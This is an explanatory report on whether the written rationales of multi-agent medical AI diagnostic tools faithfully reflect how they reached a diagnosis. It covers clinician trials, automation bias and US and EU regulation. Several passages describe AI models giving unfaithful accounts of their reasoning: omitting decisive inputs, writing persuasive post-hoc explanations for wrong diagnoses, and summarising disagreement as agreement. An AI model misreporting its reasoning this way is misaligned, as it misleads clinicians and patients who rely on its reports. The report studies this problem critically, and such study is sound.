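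Agents that are given the record again may not use it. ColaCare's specialists analyse the case afresh at the start of every round. Yet across the systems Zhu and colleagues audited, the auditor marked 74% to 91% of second-round analyses as repetition, depending on the dataset. To check whether a second round added evidence, a clinician can look in it for a finding from the record that no first-round opinion mentioned.

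## Do explanations help clinicians judge a diagnosis?

Clinicians usually become more accurate when they see the answer of a good AI tool, but adding an explanation has so far seldom produced a clear further gain. The main exception is a trial with radiologists, though its result is less certain than its headline claim suggests. Clinicians also seem more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when the support for a wrong one looks good. These experiments measured how explanations affected people's decisions, not whether the explanations accurately reflected how the AI reached its diagnosis. In one large study, one model made the diagnoses and a different one wrote the explanations.

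### What a clinician uses an explanation for

The doctor treating the breathless woman might read the tool's report for several purposes. Some require a faithful account of how the tool reached "embolism", while others require only an argument the doctor can check.

| Use | Is a checkable argument enough? |
|---|---|
| Checking the evidence | Yes. She can look up each cited finding in the record |
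| Catching an error | Only if the error appears in the text |
| Setting her confidence | Partly. It helps her weigh the evidence, but not decide whether the tool's agreement is independent support |
| Contesting the advice | Yes, if she objects to the conclusion. No, if she objects to how the tool reached it |
| Informing the patient | Yes, for "Why do you think I have a clot?" No, for "Why did the computer say so?" |

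Suppose again that the nurse's "query PE" changed every agent's answer. The report leaves out the note and cites the surgery, the low oxygen and the clear X-ray. Those findings are still good reasons for a CT scan, and the doctor can confirm all three in a minute. The omission matters more when she decides how confident to be. If the same note made her suspect a clot, she may take the tool's answer as a second opinion when it only repeats the nurse's guess.

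A rationale can also leave out the error. An agent might misread the X-ray, rely on that misreading and then write only about the surgery, so the doctor couldn't catch the mistake by reading the rationale. And if she suspects that a tool dismissed a patient's chest pain because the patient was a young woman, a rationale that never mentions sex would wrongly reassure her. GPT-3.5's explanations of its choice between two nursing candidates had the same omission.

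### From heatmaps to written reasons

In the best-known early experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. They all then saw AI predictions for further cases, and about half also got a heatmap. The heatmap showed where on the chest X-ray the model was "looking", according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A reasonably accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without the heatmap and 4.4 points with it.

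The team also used models deliberately trained to be biased. Clinicians' accuracy then fell to 61.7% without the heatmap and 63.9% with it, as AuntMinnieEurope reports in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The gap of about two points could be chance. A heatmap is meant to show the model's process, so clinicians may miss a bias even with something closer to a faithful account than a written rationale. A highlighted patch of X-ray may just be hard to interpret. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical imaging studies, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it only to 88.5%.

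Written reasons look more promising, since a doctor can dispute a written claim, but an early randomised trial found little benefit from giving physicians access to a language model (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). The 50 physicians could use either GPT-4 with their normal resources or the normal resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points above the group without it. The trial didn't isolate the effect of explanations, but the physicians with GPT-4 could ask it to explain its reasoning at any length and still scored only slightly higher.

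### When one model explains another's diagnosis

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published the study behind recent reports that explanations don't make physicians more accurate. In the study's 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from 12 photographs each, with and without AI. One of four groups saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and the other three each saw a prediction with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation.

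The image model couldn't write, so the researchers sent each of its diagnoses, right or wrong, to GPT-4V and asked for an explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, had no access to the image model's computation. Its explanations were written to support diagnoses already made, and they could match what drove the predictions only by coincidence.

Without AI, the physicians put the correct disease first 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The 8.1-point difference wasn't statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so the explanations may have reduced accuracy or made no difference, but they are unlikely to have helped much.

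The explanations did seem to help physicians judge how sure to be. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes this as a better sense of when to be confident and when to be cautious. However, the comparison is with no AI at all, so some of the improvement may come from the prediction itself. There is better evidence for the written explanations in cases where the AI was wrong, because the other kinds of explanation weakened the link between confidence and accuracy and the written kind didn't. But only about 38 physicians saw each kind, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports no substantial effect on calibration in two non-medical tasks.

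If the benefit is real, it came from text that did not describe how the tool made its diagnosis. An argument that physicians could check was apparently enough to help them notice when their own judgment was poorly supported.

The data don't fully support the conclusion by Xu, Hu and colleagues that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, or Zewe's report in the university's news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians caught them. If a physician swapped one wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis, the accuracy figures wouldn't show it. Roughly 380 of the physicians' decisions involved a wrong prediction, and at an accuracy of 11.5%, only about 44 of those would have been right to begin with. The comparison with medical students is more informative. On the same task, a larger share of the students were right only when the AI was right,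 which suggests that training offers some protection.

When physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own, more of them were right only when the AI was right. This increase was largest, at 19 points, among those who got written explanations.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

The same study had 623 lay participants, whose task was to tell melanoma from a harmless mole. Their accuracy changed as follows:

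| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation thus added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away a further 6.5 when it was wrong. Each participant saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones, so the average effect of the text was positive:

(10/12 × 4.8) − (2/12 × 6.5) = 2.9 points

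By the same arithmetic, these explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. The gain can come entirely from people following the advice more often, without getting any better at telling good advice from bad.

The lay participants also trusted explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. In one case, the AI had labelled a harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation supported the label with the claim that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how a doctor may then have to talk the patient out of the wrong diagnosis as well as find the right one.

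### The radiologists' trial

More encouragingly, a randomised trial published in 2026 found that step-by-step explanations made radiologists more accurate. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Some worked without AI. The others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation (63 words on average), a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons (209 words), or a step-by-step explanation, which the paper calls chain of thought (189 words). Those given the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given little or no explanation.

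Spitzer and colleagues believe that the steps helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. Their own figures for how often radiologists adopted its diagnosis (for the list, its first choice) suggest something else:

| GPT-4's output | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
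| Step-by-step | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step output as often as the short one, so the extra steps didn't help them reject the wrong diagnosis. They followed correct diagnoses more often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong, which looks more like being persuaded by the explanation than checking it. These results come from only a few cases per condition, so they aren't conclusive.

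GPT-4 was also more accurate when prompted for steps (80% against 75%), so that group got better advice. When the researchers kept only cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. They point out that this also removes the cases where support could matter most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the step-by-step format. The benefit may be real, but it's hard to say how much of it came from radiologists judging the advice better.

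In the paper's example, the step-by-step explanation begins with the diagnosis and then lists the findings that support it. MeDxAgent's specialists also give their rationales after their answers.

Radiologists adopted the first diagnosis in the ranked list 80% of the time when both that diagnosis and the explanation for it were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses feels complete, so readers stop looking for others. This is a concern for multi-agent tools, many of which produce ranked lists.

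### When wrong advice comes with good-looking evidence

Some tools cite sources instead of writing out their reasoning. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use one such tool, CORA. Forty-six physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

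The average hides a split that depends on how the physicians judged the citations:

| | Found at least one citation supportive | Found none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

It was reasonable for physicians to rely on the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% when they didn't. But when this signal misled physicians, most gave up a correct answer. Chanda and colleagues think a source that covers the right disease but doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no source, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

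The second row of the table is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't vary the citations. Physicians who were already unsure may have rated a passage more generously. The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations.

Physicians can defer to wrong advice even after training in how to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. This difference is averaged over all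 six cases, so scores probably fell further on the three with errors.

Clinicians can also defer to a suggestion that comes without an explanation. In a mammogram study that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists saw only a suggested category. When the suggested category was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. An explanation can therefore add to an already strong tendency to defer or, if it is good enough, counteract it.

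### Ten agents, a page each

No published trial appears to have shown clinicians the transcript of a multi-agent diagnosis and measured whether it helped them judge the diagnosis. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared the accuracy of a group of agents with that of people, which is a different question. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) leaves tests with physicians to future work. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of physicians' trust, suggests having several models share their reasoning on a case, but only as a design idea.

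The closest test is *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), in which physicians could see a model's tool calls, or when it used outside software. Across 315 cases, they trusted this model more than one without tools, and they attributed their trust to the visible calls. They still over-relied on it in 23.9% of the cases it got wrong. Higher trust is not evidence of faithfulness, and neither are the high marks that physicians gave GPT-5 in Afolabi and colleagues' study. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 because the interfaces of newer models hide many of these steps, so some clinicians may now see fewer of a model's steps than they could a year or two ago.

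The length of the rationales is also a practical obstacle. If ten agents write 500 words each, a clinician reading 240 words a minute needs about 21 minutes to read them all, and a second round doubles that. Physicians with GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' trial spent less than nine minutes on an entire case. Checking the claims takes longer than reading them, because the clinician has to find each one in the record.

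The physician study of CORA had a much lighter reading load. Its designers left out questions with more than five cited passages, highlighted the relevant sentences and planned 20 to 30 minutes for all 16 questions, less than two minutes each. Physicians still accepted unsound support. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. If that holds for transcripts, a complete log could make a busy doctor defer more than a short one would. A summary is quicker to read, but the doctor then depends on it to report the agents' arguments faithfully, and some of the synthesisers that Zhu and colleagues audited described incompatible arguments as agreement.

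### Does a diagnosis need an explanation at all?

Some researchers would rather have proof that a tool works than an explanation of its decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has always used treatments whose mechanisms nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Evidence of its effects justified its use, and London thinks the same standard should apply to AI. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that existing methods can't reliably explain an individual decision, and that hospitals should put thorough validation first. They still thought explanations could help developers find faults. Ghassemi is also an author of the dermatology study,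 whose accuracy results fit her earlier view better than its confidence results do.

The opposing view focuses on patients. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who can't say why a tool recommends something can't discuss it properly with the patient. Ploug and Holm, who write on medical ethics, hold that patients must be able to contest an AI diagnosis, and that this requires information about the data the system uses, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work is divided between it and doctors. Even a faithful rationale from a specialist agent provides very little of this information.

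EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a later *JAMA* article in which the investor Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others argue that AI already outdoes physicians at diagnosis and that keeping a human in the loop may make results worse. Several of the experiments above partly support them. GPT-4 alone beat every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial, and the physicians who used CORA did no better than CORA itself. But these experiments used written cases with known answers, whereas a doctor on a ward also examines the patient and notices what the record has left out.

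Validation is a better basis than explanations for deciding whether to buy a tool, but it can't identify which of the tool's answers are wrong. If a tool is right 83% of the time, the doctor still has to find the other 17% by using the patient, further tests and whatever the tool has written. For the breathless woman, a CT scan will settle the question, so a weak explanation does little harm. If the woman's blood pressure were collapsing and the doctor had to choose a clot-dissolving drug before any scan, the doctor would need good reasons at once, though they could be her own. The argument from performance is also still weak for tools such as MAI-DxO, which have only simulated results.

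### Doctors misreport their reasons too

People are also unreliable about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one, yet none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Answer position likewise influenced the language models that Turpin and colleagues studied, but never appeared in the models' explanations.

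Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people asked for their reasons often produce a plausible theory instead of a memory. A cardiologist's letter may partly be such a theory, but hospitals accept it because colleagues can check its argument against the record. An agent's rationale deserves the same check, and it would be odd to reject it just because nobody can prove that it describes the real cause of the agent's conclusion.

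Nobody should call the letter a record of what drove the diagnosis, so comparing a transcript to it doesn't justify describing the transcript that way. The cardiologist's opinion also carries weight for reasons unrelated to her self-knowledge, none of which apply to a panel of agents running on one model. She has a licence and a track record, she answers for her mistakes, and her training wasn't identical to the haematologist's.

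Developers can also test software in a way that is impossible with doctors. In an afternoon, a developer can have a cardiology agent assess the same patient fifty times, with the troponin result missing from half of the charts and no memory of the earlier assessments. "Doctors can't explain themselves either" is therefore a poor excuse for not having tried this test.

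## What do regulators require an explanation to contain?

Neither American nor European rules on medical AI expressly require a developer to run a test like that one. They mostly call for information about the tool, such as its purpose, the data behind it and how well it performed. Some also call for reasons for the individual result. None requires evidence that those reasons produced the result, although a few phrases could support such a requirement. As of early December 2026, one set of American rules will soon no longer be in force, and the main European rules have yet to take effect.

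### When an explanation keeps software out of FDA review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and diagnostic software can count as one. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, a software function must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
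2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

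Under the review condition, a developer can sell a tool without going through the FDA if the tool explains itself well enough and meets the other conditions. A convincing rationale is therefore worth money to the developer whether or not it is faithful. The condition also concerns whether the developer intends the software to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, not whether doctors manage to do so. Experiments with clinicians show mixed results on whether they do in practice.

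The agency's current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated January 29 that replaced a version from three weeks earlier. The four conditions are law, but the guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the review condition in some other way. The FDA recommends that they provide four kinds of information:

| Recommended information | What it might look like in the breathless woman's case |
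|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | "For hospital doctors assessing adults with new breathlessness" |
| The inputs the software needs, in plain language | "Reads the triage note, vital signs, laboratory results and written X-ray report" |
| How the developer built and validated the algorithm, with the data and study results | "Three specialist agents and a synthesiser, all running on one language model; tested on 2,000 patients at five hospitals" |
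| Facts about this patient, including anything missing or unexpected | "Oxygen 91%, surgery three weeks ago. No D-dimer result" (a blood test that helps to rule out clots) |

The first three rows would be the same for every patient, and only the last concerns the woman herself. The FDA adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example which of her findings matched the criteria in a guideline. It also warns against information overload and advises developers to put the most relevant information first. Printing ten agents' opinions in full would therefore not meet the FDA's advice any better, but a short report with a link to the transcript would fit it well.

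Developers of multi-agent tools may struggle to provide the information in the third row. A company that builds on GPT-4o can describe its own test cases, but OpenAI has not published a full account of the model's training data. The FDA also recommends describing the results of clinical studies, but researchers have tested most published tools on written cases.

### Does "basis" mean the evidence or the cause?

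Suppose again that the nurse's "query PE" changed every agent's answer and the final report doesn't mention it. Whether the doctor can review the "basis" of this recommendation depends on what "basis" means.

The requirement could refer to the medical grounds for the recommendation, which in this report are the surgery, the low oxygen and the clear X-ray. The doctor can check these herself, which would serve the law's stated aim that she rely on her own judgment. On this reading, the report would pass.

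It could also mean whatever the software relied on, in which case the report fails because it leaves out the nurse's note. Some of the FDA's wording supports this reading. It wants developers to identify "the inputs used to generate the recommendations". In one of its examples, a tool reads a patient's record and suggests non-urgent follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and states its purpose, users and patients. The FDA would still regulate the tool as a device, partly because the doctor isn't told "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". The nurse's note was a key variable in the woman's case.

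The second reading fits the example better, but it would be hard to enforce. The FDA doesn't ask developers to show that the variables they list are the ones that influenced the output. It does mention usability testing, which can establish whether doctors understand an explanation but not whether it is true. Because an exempt tool doesn't go through review before sale, the agency would usually have no occasion to check.

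The guidance also seems to have been written for simpler software. In the three worked examples that satisfy the review condition, the software matches a kidney patient's record to treatment guidelines, searches a database of cancer studies, or compares a lung patient's daily steps with those of similar patients. Programs like these can report the rule or comparison they applied, but a specialist agent's rationale doesn't reliably show how the agent reached its conclusion.

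The FDA may address this later. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August on the "unique risks" and potential of generative AI in patient care. A discussion paper creates no duties for developers.

The FDA already recommends telling the doctor about unexpected input, and the nurse's suspected diagnosis, entered in a field meant for symptoms, arguably counts. A developer could simply add the line "The triage note already suggests embolism," which would let the doctor discount the tool's agreement even if nobody had measured how much the note affected its output.

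### Would the woman's tool qualify for the exemption?

A multi-agent diagnostic tool would probably count as a device under FDA rules, however good its rationales are. Agents that read only written X-ray reports and single troponin results could meet the first condition, which concerns the type of data, because both count as medical information. The tool would fail that condition, and so be a device, if an agent analysed the X-ray itself or a series of troponin readings over 24 hours, which the FDA treats as a pattern.

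The bigger obstacle is time. The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the software's recommendation. Its examples of devices include software that uses reported ST changes and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The woman's tool seems very similar, since it uses her heart tracing report and troponin to help distinguish a heart attack from a clot in an emergency department.

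A developer could point out that the FDA also describes urgency as something it "considers" alongside the level of automation, which sounds like one factor among several rather than an automatic disqualification. The FDA also says that it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, even if the software gives only one because the alternatives are highly improbable. A developer might therefore label the tool for non-urgent use and claim the exemption, even though a doctor in the emergency department could still open it.

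The agency has largely moved urgency from one condition to another. According to the National Law Review, the January 6 version removed most of the language under which urgent use automatically failed the third condition, on recommendations, and added urgency to the discussion of the review condition. One remaining reference looked like an oversight. The January 29 version deleted a reference of this kind, although several device examples still cite both conditions. The change makes sense for this subject because it treats a shortage of time as a reason an explanation may not work.

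If the tool is a device, its developer has to meet the FDA's device requirements, which centre on whether the tool is safe and effective for its intended use. A faithful rationale might help show this, but a tool can have good clinical results and poor explanations.

### The model cards that are about to disappear

Another office in the US health department, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, its HTI-1 rule has required certified software that includes a predictive tool to give users a kind of label describing the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the label has 31 "source attributes". They cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data it learned from, its validation and performance,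 and plans for monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the description must be in plain language and available to users directly or through a link.

Mondaq's legal analysis, *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, concludes that language models will likely also count as predictive tools under this rule if a developer of certified software supplies them to support decisions. A multi-agent tool that a hospital bought separately from a start-up would not meet that condition.

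These attributes all describe the tool rather than what produced a particular patient's result, so the woman's doctor could read a complete and accurate label and still not learn about the nurse's note.

ONC has finalized the removal of this label in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, which appeared in the *Federal Register* on October 28. GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives its main effective date as December 28, 2026. As of early December, the HTI-1 label is still required, but only for about three more weeks. HTI-5 also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

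ONC scaled back much of the rest of its proposal. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, published when the office was called ASTP/ONC, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes 14. The office kept its plan to drop the AI labels, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed it.

The office's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that the paperwork discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. The first reason is believable because doctors have little time. Some commenters replied that the label was mainly for hospital staff who choose and monitor such tools. That is a good answer because those staff have time to compare a developer's promises with what the tool does.

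Nonalgorithmic goes slightly too far in arguing that this information will now exist only where a hospital demands it in a contract. A developer who wants the FDA exemption still has a reason to describe the tool's data and validation, since the agency recommends both. But the recommendation isn't binding, so a hospital that wants to be sure of getting the information should require it in the contract. In the same clause, it could also ask for deletion tests of the rationales, which HTI-1 never required.

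### Europe: instructions for doctors

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and medical software can enter that category in two ways. Under Annex I, which lists existing product laws, an AI system that is a medical device is high-risk if the medical device regulation requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

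| | Diagnostic tool that is a medical device | Emergency triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Route into the high-risk category | Annex I | Annex III |
| Articles 13 and 14 (information and human oversight) | Apply from August 2, 2028 | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
| Article 86 (patient's right to an explanation) | Doesn't apply | Applies |

These dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment that postponed the original ones. A triage system can also be a medical device, in which case its developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. The rules for ordinary diagnostic tools could change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of Annex I, which would mean that Articles 13 and 14 no longer apply to them directly.

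Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system must come with instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

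"Interpret" is as ambiguous as the American "basis". It may mean only that the doctor should understand what "embolism, 90%" means and how often such answers are right, or it may mean that she should be able to tell why the tool gave this answer for this patient. The first reading seems more likely, because "where applicable" suggests that the Act allows systems that cannot explain individual results.

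If a developer does offer rationales, though, its instructions must describe them accurately, because Article 13 also requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". If the developer says there that the report shows what led to each diagnosis, but has found in its own tests that the report often leaves out decisive information, the instructions are incorrect. The developer could comply by improving the rationales, or by describing them as arguments for the doctor to check. The second option would take much less work, because the duty applies to the instructions and not to every sentence an agent writes.

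Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

Arguably, rationales therefore have to be faithful. A doctor misinterprets the output if she takes the three agents' agreement as independent support when they all followed the nurse's note. But she can still examine the woman, order the scan and reject the diagnosis, and Article 14 doesn't mention reasons. A developer could plausibly meet it with training, warnings and a clear way to override the tool.

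### Europe: explanations for patients

Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives patients any rights. A person can ask a hospital for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

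The right covers only uses listed in Annex III. Under Article 86, the woman has a right to an explanation if a triage system wrongly sends her to the back of the queue, but not if an ordinary diagnostic device wrongly diagnoses her with acid reflux. A tool that an emergency department uses when patients arrive may be hard to classify. On a narrow reading, a triage system must be designed by its developer to sort patients by urgency. A broader reading would include a diagnostic tool whose answers are meant to decide who sees a doctor first.

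It is also unclear how much the output must influence a decision for the right to apply. The article refers to decisions taken "on the basis of" the output, while the Act's preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. A nurse who glances at a triage score and then decides for herself might trigger the right under the article's wording but not under the preamble's.

Suppose a triage nurse had typed "anxious" in the woman's record, and the word led a triage system to rate her as non-urgent. The system's rationale cites her normal temperature and clear X-ray. When she asks why she waited four hours, the hospital tells her that software suggested the rating, that a nurse accepted it, and that the main elements were the temperature and the X-ray. This answer is honest if "main elements" means the considerations on which the staff acted, but wrong if it means whatever determined the rating.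 The hospital cannot know that it is wrong unless the developer has tested the rationales.

European data protection law comes closer to demanding a faithful account. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The court suggested that it might be adequate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is very close to the counterfactual edit that researchers use.

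However, this right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, and a doctor normally makes the diagnosis. The same court has treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could likewise argue that an AI system's diagnosis is an automated decision if her doctor merely signs it off, but it is unclear whether that argument would succeed in a hospital case.

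### Shared principles from three regulators

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. These non-binding principles recommend telling the relevant people, including patients where appropriate, about a device's purpose, development, performance, limitations and, "when available", logic. They also discuss when and where to present this information, for example in a warning that appears when the user needs it.

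The principles define logic as information about how a result was reached or the basis for a decision. As in the American statute, the "or" leaves a choice. An account of the computation would count, and apparently so would a set of medical grounds. The advice is to provide this information "when available", so a developer can follow it even if no account of the device's logic exists.

There seems to be no direct successor to this document. In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, issued ten broader principles of good machine learning practice. Under one of them, developers should give users clear, essential information. That aim is sensible, but the principle doesn't add a test of whether an explanation is faithful.

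### The same report under each rule

| Rule | Information about the tool | Reasons for this patient's result | Evidence that the reasons are faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advice on the exemption | Recommended | Recommended, including key variables | Not mentioned |
| HTI-1, until December 28, 2026 | Required | Not required | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Required | Only a description of any explanation feature, on the modest reading | Not required, but the instructions must be correct |
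| AI Act, Article 14 | Enough to understand its limits | Enough to interpret the output | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Its role in the decision | Main elements of the decision, if the patient asks | Not required |
| Joint principles of 2024 | Recommended | Logic, when available | Not mentioned |

The woman's report would do reasonably well in the middle column, because it cites her own findings and a hospital could give her those findings as the main elements of the decision. The absence of the nurse's note would count against the report only under the stricter readings of "basis", "interpret" and "main elements".

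On its own, the same report would fail most of the requirements in the first column. It doesn't identify the patients the tool is meant for, describe how the developer validated it or list which test results were missing. The developer could fix all of that with a good manual and a few extra lines in the report, without making the rationale any more faithful. Conversely, a report that openly stated "The triage note raised the probability of embolism from 55% to 90%" would still fall short if it came without information about the tool's development and performance.

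None of these rules expressly requires a tool to report disagreement among its parts, either. A regulator might consider it misleading to leave the cardiology agent's first opinion out of the woman's report. But the rules treat the tool as a single system with a single output, so a developer could reasonably conclude that they don't cover an agent's opinion from before the discussion.

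## Which designs and audits make the explanation more faithful?

Several research groups have redesigned multi-agent diagnostic tools to make the agents' reasons easier to check. In these designs, agents have to name a medical fact, quote the record or test a finding before they argue from it. These changes are useful, but the researchers mostly measured accuracy, agreement or physicians' preferences, not whether the reasons in the final report were the real reasons for the diagnosis. To find that out, a developer has to rerun the tool with parts of it removed or altered, which takes fairly little computation for a panel of three specialists.

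### Named facts and recorded votes

Wang and Yang's Grounded Debate Protocol changes only the agents' instructions. Each agent must write one claim that could be disproved and a ground, which is the medical fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim. During the discussion, it must also agree with, disagree with or extend a particular claim by another agent. It may switch answers only if another agent offers a more compelling ground or it finds a factual error in its own reasoning.

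In the breathless woman's case, the cardiology agent might claim that a clot explains the raised troponin, cite strain on the right side of the heart as evidence, and agree with the respiratory agent's claim about low oxygen and a clear X-ray. A reader could check each part separately.

Wang and Yang's alignment score rates how similar the rationales of agreeing agents are. On MedQA, the protocol scored 0.952, compared with 0.892 for ordinary debate. The gain was 1.4 to 2.0 standard deviations across their three tests. The labels explain little of it, since deleting the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" before scoring shrank the gain by only 6% to 10%. Agents wrote about 9% more text under the protocol. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower with Qwen and 6 points lower with Llama, though neither difference was statistically significant.

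None of this measures faithfulness. Wang and Yang treat alignment as separate from whether one agent's reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Three agents that all followed the nurse's "query PE" could give the same sound reason and still score close to 1. The stance is also only the agent's account of why it switched. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, small models had often settled on a new answer before they wrote any reasons, and telling them to switch only for good reasons may not change that.

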